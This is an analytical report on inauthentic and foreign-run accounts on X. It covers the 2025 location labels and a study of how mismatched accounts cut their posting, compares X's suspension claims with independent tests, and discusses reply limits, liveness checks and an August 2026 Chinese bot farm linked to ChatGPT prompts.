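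Operators with a government's resources are also the best able to get around the label. X may detect an ordinary VPN, but Lesser and Siskind think it would have more trouble with residential proxies, which send traffic through someone's home internet connection. An operator in St Petersburg could use one to appear to be in Ohio. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech expected the location data to be most useful in its first days, before operators adapted.

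### What exposed accounts did next

The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from Chuai, Renault and colleagues (September 2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*. They began with 2.9 million users from three collections of posts gathered before the launch. The first was about the 2024 US election, the second consisted of posts that people had asked chatbots such as Grok to fact-check, and the third came from searches for climate misinformation, vaccine misinformation and conspiracy theories. The researchers needed old data because X shows only the location an account currently claims, and an exposed account can edit its profile, as TRUMP_ARMY_ did.

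The researchers used a language model to pick out accounts whose profiles gave a location in the United States and mentioned US politics, which left 261,250 accounts. X's new labels placed 4,100 of these outside the United States. The researchers chose another 4,100 at random from the accounts whose locations matched, and collected about five million posts and replies by the two groups over 21 weeks, seven before the launch and fourteen after it.

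They estimated the feature's effect using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that matched accounts published 100 posts a week before the launch and 90 after it, perhaps because of the holidays. If the label had no effect, mismatched accounts that also started at 100 should have fallen to about 90 too. If they fell to 78.2 instead, the extra drop is 11.8 posts, or 13.1% of the expected 90. Looking only at the mismatched accounts would have shown a drop of nearly 22%, almost half of which had nothing to do with the label.

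The study's estimate is 13.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.2% to 15.0%. It comes from a regression for counts, in which the coefficient β, about −0.14, measures the extra change. The formula *e*^β − 1 converts β to a percentage.

The method assumes that without the label, the two groups would have followed parallel trends. Their trends were nearly parallel before the launch, but the mismatched accounts' activity was already slipping slightly relative to the others in the final month, while X was testing the feature on its staff. The estimated drop is therefore 15.4% when measured against the first three weeks of the study, but 11.7% against the four weeks just before the launch. A variant of the method that doesn't require parallel trends gives a drop of roughly 9%. The label probably reduced activity by around a tenth.

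The average hides large differences between regions.

| Where X placed the account | Mismatched accounts | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% (not statistically significant) |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% (not statistically significant) |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% (not statistically significant) |

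Chuai and colleagues use these differences to address the problem that a mismatch may be innocent, as when an American moves to Toronto and never updates her profile. They argue that genuine moves are more likely to be to Canada or Europe than to Africa or Asia, so the drop is largest where deception is the most likely explanation. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Users may also have mocked accounts labelled "Nigeria" more than those labelled "Canada", which would give honest emigrants in Lagos more reason to post less. However, replies that pointed out a mismatch were rare, rising from 0.1% to 0.7% of the replies that mismatched accounts received.

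VPNs cause a similar problem because they can make an American appear to be abroad. X had flagged 36% of the mismatched accounts for possible VPN use, compared with 7.6% of the matched ones. The large drops in Africa and Asia remained when the researchers excluded the flagged accounts.

Suspensions could explain part of the drop, since a suspended account can't post. X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts (3.0%) and 14 of the matched ones (0.3%), but the researchers could not find out when. They had no posts from about half of the 125, so those accounts could not have affected the result. If the other 60 or so posted at an average rate and were suspended right after the launch, they would account for one or two percentage points of the 13.1% drop. They would account for more if they posted unusually often.

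Readers reacted much less than the account owners did. Replies and reposts per post did not change detectably (−1.2%, interval −6.7% to +4.6%). X shows the location on the profile, not next to each post, so most people who repost something never see it. X also had no built-in way to filter out posts by country as of October 2026, according to TechyGeeksHome.

The mismatched accounts sent 10.3% fewer replies to people in the United States. Their replies to people elsewhere fell by 5.2%, which was not statistically significant. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the accounts reduced their replies to Americans in particular, but the two drops could be the same size, because the interval for the 5.2% figure runs from a 14.5% drop to a 5.1% rise.

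### Scammers, partisans or both

Before the launch, clear scams made up an average of 1.7% of a mismatched account's original posts and 0.2% of a matched account's. Posts about cryptocurrency made up 3.8% and 1.0%, respectively. Mismatched accounts also posted slightly more misleading content but were less abusive. Chuai and colleagues conclude that these accounts resemble cross-border fraud at least as much as foreign political influence.

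The evidence for fraud is modest, since more than 98% of the average mismatched account's posts were not clear scams. The study also offers little evidence against state involvement, because it measured scams directly but had no comparable way to identify accounts that a government was paying for. An account's partisan leaning is a poor indicator of state backing, because governments often run accounts on both sides of an argument. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, posed as Black activists in 2016.

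The two groups had no detectable difference in partisan leaning before the launch. In both groups, right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by nearly two to one, which is consistent with the many pro-Trump accounts exposed in November. The study suggests that the foreign-run accounts had much the same politics as the American ones around them.

Afterwards, accounts that had posted more right-leaning content cut their activity by 21.2%, while those that had posted less of it cut theirs by 12.2%. The study found no such difference for left-leaning content. This may be because the users and reporters looking for impostors focused on Trump supporters, but the study did not test that explanation.

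The researchers warn that their sample can't show how common mismatches are, so finding 4,100 among 261,250 accounts doesn't establish that 1.6% of supposedly American political accounts are foreign-run. False positives are also as much a problem here as in bot detection. If X's labels were 99% accurate, about 2,600 genuine Americans among the 261,250 would appear to be abroad, enough to make up well over half of the 4,100, compared with only 26 if the labels were 99.99% accurate. The language model made mistakes too. Its country classification matched a stronger model's in only 83.5% of a sample of 200 profiles, and a foreigner whom it wrongly classified as claiming to be American would usually end up in the mismatched group. Such errors probably make the measured drop too small, because people who were not pretending had less reason to stop posting.

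The study also followed a fixed set of accounts, so it would record a drop in activity if an operator abandoned an exposed account and posted just as much from a new one opened through an American proxy.

Accounts with a blue checkmark cut their activity by only 4%, compared with 21.4% for those without one. Only subscribers can earn X's creator payments, which depend on engagement. Engagement per post held steady, so someone in Lagos posting rage bait for money had little reason to stop. Scammers have more to lose from the location label because they need strangers to trust them, and a cautious target may check their profile before sending money. Accounts that had posted more about cryptocurrency cut their activity by 25.7%, about twice as much as the rest.

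## Account removals and tests for human users, 2024 to late 2026

A misleading account stays online when X labels its location. X still responds to fake accounts mainly by suspending them, and it has announced several large removals since 2024. The numbers differ so much that they can't all measure the same thing.

### What X says it has removed

| Announced | By | Claim | Compared with 2024's average rate |
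|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Elon Musk | A "system purge" of bots and trolls | No number given |
| October 2025 | Nikita Bier, head of product | 1.7 million bots that spammed replies | 19 hours' worth |
| March 2026 | Wifredo Fernández, government affairs | 799 million accounts suspended in 2024 for spam and manipulation | About 1,500 a minute |
| April 2026 | Bier | 208 bots suspended a minute | One-seventh of the rate |
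| July 2026 | Bier | 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply | 28 minutes' worth |

The April 2026 campaign removed accounts at a far lower rate than the 2024 average, though Social Media Today described it as a major purge. Bier was probably counting something narrower than Fernández, such as bots that were already posting, but he didn't specify what he counted.

Fernández gave his figure to British MPs, as recorded in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026). One MP, Edward Morello, asked how a site with about 600 million active users could have removed 800 million accounts. Fernández replied that X doesn't count the removed accounts as active users, and that it catches many of them before they can post. He also said X blocks billions of attempts to create accounts every day. The 800 million is a total for a whole year, so it can't include those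 attempts.

Morello then cited academic research from 2024 that put inauthentic accounts at about 12% of active users. Fernández did not know the research. He said X was "quite confident" that its active users were real, but gave no estimate of how many fake ones remained.

X's published totals are easy to misread too. In September 2024 the company reported nearly 5.3 million suspensions for the first half of that year, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*, but that total evidently leaves out spam. For the second half, X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 4.2 million suspensions for offences such as harassment and, separately, 335.7 million for manipulation and spam. Subtracting those 335.7 million from Fernández's annual figure leaves about 463 million spam suspensions in the first half, nearly 90 times the 5.3 million reported.

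Even a perfect count of removals wouldn't show how many bots are left. If bots come and go at a steady rate, the number online at any moment equals the number removed per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. X suspended about 2.2 million accounts a day in 2024. About 90,000 of them would have been online at once if they lasted an hour on average, or 22 million if they lasted ten days. These figures exclude any bots that X never caught. A rise in suspensions could mean that X has got better at finding bots or that more bots are arriving.

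The count also includes an unknown number of real people's accounts. In the second half of 2024, staff made 183,343 of the 335.7 million spam suspensions, or about one in 1,800, and software made the rest. If 0.1% of the suspensions were mistakes, X suspended about 336,000 genuine accounts in those six months. Users can appeal, but X's report doesn't include the number of spam suspensions it reversed.

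The MPs also asked how many coordinated networks the platforms had removed. Meta's witness said more than 250, and TikTok's said 38 in the previous six months. Fernández had no number for X. The committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, asked him about 1,300 accounts that supported Scottish independence and had reportedly received 224 million views. They had gone quiet when Iran's internet was shut down. This is better evidence of where the operators were than an Iranian app label, because an outage in Iran wouldn't stop people in Scotland from posting. Fernández said X had acted against "a number of accounts" in the group, partly because of outside reports, but he couldn't say how many.

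### Independent tests of X's record

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) compared English-language posts from before and after Musk bought the platform, covering January 2022 to June 9, 2023. The study used three measures to find accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. These coordinated accounts did not post significantly less or get fewer likes and reposts after the purchase by any of the three measures.

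Some of the evidence pointed to an increase in inauthentic activity. Randomly chosen accounts had higher bot scores after the purchase, and there were many more posts promoting cryptocurrency, which tended to come from bot-like accounts. Bot scores are unreliable for individual accounts, so the study's results on coordination are stronger evidence. The researchers also found about 50% more hate speech per week, while the total number of posts rose by only 8%. They could not tell whether Musk's policies caused any of these changes.

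X cut off the team's API access during the study, and their general sample shrank from 25 minutes of posts a day to five minutes. The study shows that Musk had not beaten the bots by mid-2023, but its data end before every removal in the table above, so it can't show whether the later campaigns worked.

X did much better in a test from late 2025. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an annual experiment by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The researchers wrote posts on seven platforms and paid commercial sellers to have fake accounts like, share and comment on the posts and follow the accounts that published them. Because the researchers had bought the engagement, they knew it was fake and didn't need a bot detector. They then waited to see how much of it the platforms would remove.

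After five weeks, X had removed 82% of the fake accounts the researchers identified there, compared with an average of 50% across the platforms. The report's summary gives the figure for X as "approximately half", apparently because it combines accounts with likes and other interactions. The share of fake engagement still on X after four weeks fell from 82% in 2022 to 62% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

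This is the best evidence that X's removals have improved, but it covers cheap accounts that sellers reuse for different customers, and these are easier to catch than an account that one operator runs carefully. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, X removed only 2.5% within five days. X's software had presumably already missed the accounts in that sample, so reporting bots may have little effect.

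Suspension costs operators very little. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found fake X accounts on sale for about 1.3 euro cents each. At that price, replacing all 799 million accounts suspended in 2024 would have cost about €10 million, split among all spammers. The researchers also created X accounts automatically, though they needed an outside service to solve the puzzles X uses to keep software out.

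Blocking bots at sign-up doesn't stop operators who use older accounts, which made most of the automated posts in one spam campaign on X. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of that campaign, which advertised child sexual abuse material, identified 731 automated accounts behind 99.4% of the posts. Just over half of these bots were less than a week old when they posted, but they produced only 11% of the automated posts. Nearly all the other bots were more than a year old, and the operators had probably bought or hijacked them.

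Companies that sell web analytics or bot detection often publish bot percentages for the whole site. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of how well posts reflect public mood, mentions one from the web-traffic company Similarweb but warns that such figures are not peer-reviewed and that bot detection has a substantial error rate. Companies that sell bot protection also benefit from high figures.

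### Limits on automated replies

Replies let accounts with no followers reach strangers, so in early 2026 X tried to make automated ones less profitable and harder to send.

On January 15 Bier banned apps that reward users for posting on X, many of them cryptocurrency-related, and cut off their API access. He blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", ForkLog (2026) reported.

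On February 23, X restricted replies sent through the API, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). X now rejects such a reply unless the original post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. This blocks unsolicited replies from spam bots that use the API, but a weather bot can still answer someone who tags it.

The restriction doesn't apply to customers on X's Enterprise plan or to posts that aren't replies, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits*. An operator can also avoid the API by using software that controls a web browser and posts through the ordinary website. Under its *Developer Guidelines*, X can permanently suspend accounts for this, but it has to detect them first. Developers who follow the rules therefore lose the ability to reply to strangers, even though spammers who were already breaking the rules can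 switch methods.

In July, five months after the restriction took effect, Bier announced that X had removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically. Most of them posted what he called "thought-leadership slop about artificial intelligence", according to Search Engine Journal. He said their owners hoped to build a following and then get paid by AI companies to promote products. If he was right, changing X's creator payments wouldn't have stopped them, because they didn't need those payments to make money.

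Bier said one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the last one. He also said X now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, including one using Grok that it had blocked the day before. If each of the 40 methods had lasted that long, the spammer would have been active for only 20 to 30 days of the six months. That would be progress, but nobody outside X has checked Bier's figures.

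The July campaign may also have caught real people. One user said that X labelled his account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. This single case isn't enough to estimate how common such errors or successful appeals are.

X has launched Grok bot accounts of its own, which may have made the bot problem worse, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). A labelled Grok bot isn't inauthentic, but it still does what Bier objected to when he explained the July removals, which was using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop".

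### Selfies and fingerprints

In October 2026 X began asking some users to prove they are human. When its systems flag an account as possibly run by a bot, the user must pass a "liveness check" by submitting a selfie video or using Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. Hutchinson reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead.

Liveness detection is a general term for techniques that check whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person present at the sensor (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). For example, the system has to tell a real face from a photograph of one. The check doesn't depend on how human the account's posts sound, which is an advantage now that detectors can't reliably recognise AI-written text.

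The check could also make false positives less harmful. When bots are rare, even the best detector tested on fox8 would flag more people than bots. Suspending everyone it flagged would be unacceptable, but if X only asks them to look into a camera, most of the real people can clear themselves in a minute. That lets X investigate accounts it isn't sure about.

The more accounts an operator runs, the more time liveness checks take. If each check took a minute and X had sent one to all 1,140 fox8 accounts, one person would have needed 19 hours to pass them all, provided X let the same face or phone clear more than one account. Musk's $8 checkmark was also supposed to make each additional account harder to sustain, but most accounts don't need a checkmark, whereas X can send a liveness check to any account it suspects.

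Passing the check shows only that a person was there at that moment, and the account's owner could switch the software back on a minute later. Someone in Lagos who poses as a Texan and types every word by hand would pass, as would an employee of a foreign government. Liveness systems also make mistakes. An operator might fool one with a convincing fake video, and a real user might fail because of a poor camera. Some real users might also be unwilling to take part.

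The privacy objection is strongest for the selfie video. Mobile ID World's *X Confirms Selfie-Based Biometric IDV Plans* notes that X changed its privacy policy some time ago to let it collect biometric information. An anonymous critic of a government may have good reason not to give any company a recording of her face, and X's location labels have already exposed more about some of these users than they wanted. Face ID and Touch ID are less intrusive because the phone does the matching and sends the app only the result. Hutchinson suggests that the hand wave could be less intrusive too.

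### The Chinese bot farm of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts in a single bot farm. X said that 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that could manipulate the debate (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). It did not name any of the accounts or say who ran them.

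Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in screenshots that X had published. Using a university platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts, he found 90 posts with the hashtag, all from January. The accounts behind them had each posted two or three times before X suspended them. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, according to Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*.

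Most of the posts linked to news stories. Several were about an auction in which PJM, an American grid operator, pays power plants to be available in future years. Others had AI-generated cartoons of data center owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills.

X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views by September 1, but Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real humans had seen the posts. His data don't quite prove that, since people can see a post without liking or sharing it, and 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200. Still, new accounts that X suspends after two or three posts are unlikely to reach many people.

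Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described what looks like the same operation. A group of ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for comments in which they posed as Americans. They also requested comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, and accounts on X posted the results with the same hashtag. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that the posts had hardly spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

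This foreign-run operation used AI-written content, and a state probably sponsored it through a contractor. It was probably also partly automated, since the ChatGPT users behind it asked for code to automate logins. OpenAI's evidence is much better than anything X published, because OpenAI could read the users' prompts and the work reports they had asked ChatGPT to edit. Both companies had an interest in the subject, though, since they depend on data centers.

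The farm also seems to conflict with Bier's statement in July that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. If he meant accounts, the remaining 0.01% of 800 million suspensions a year would be 80,000, fewer than the 200,000 in this one farm. The two claims could both be true if most of the farm was ordinary commercial spam, but X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had posted.

The political argument over Chinese influence had begun before X's announcement. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that OpenAI's findings would encourage Republicans and supporters of AI who blamed foreigners for stirring up the debate. Within days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cited the findings in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026)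 as an example of a rival using deception to stop America from building.

DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that some politicians spoke after X's announcement as if all 200,000 accounts had campaigned against data centers. That inflates the number a thousandfold. It also gets the order of events wrong, because Americans already opposed data centers over electricity prices and water use before the Chinese accounts joined in. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* cites a poll from that June in which more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on building them.

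DiResta still thinks X was right to remove the accounts, since a fake network that nobody reads today may build an audience later, but she criticises X for publishing so little. In October 2022, the day before Musk took over, Twitter gave outside researchers, including DiResta's team at Stanford, the posts of six networks it had linked to China and Iran. Her team found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. Without a similar release in 2026, Linvill had to start from a hashtag in a screenshot.
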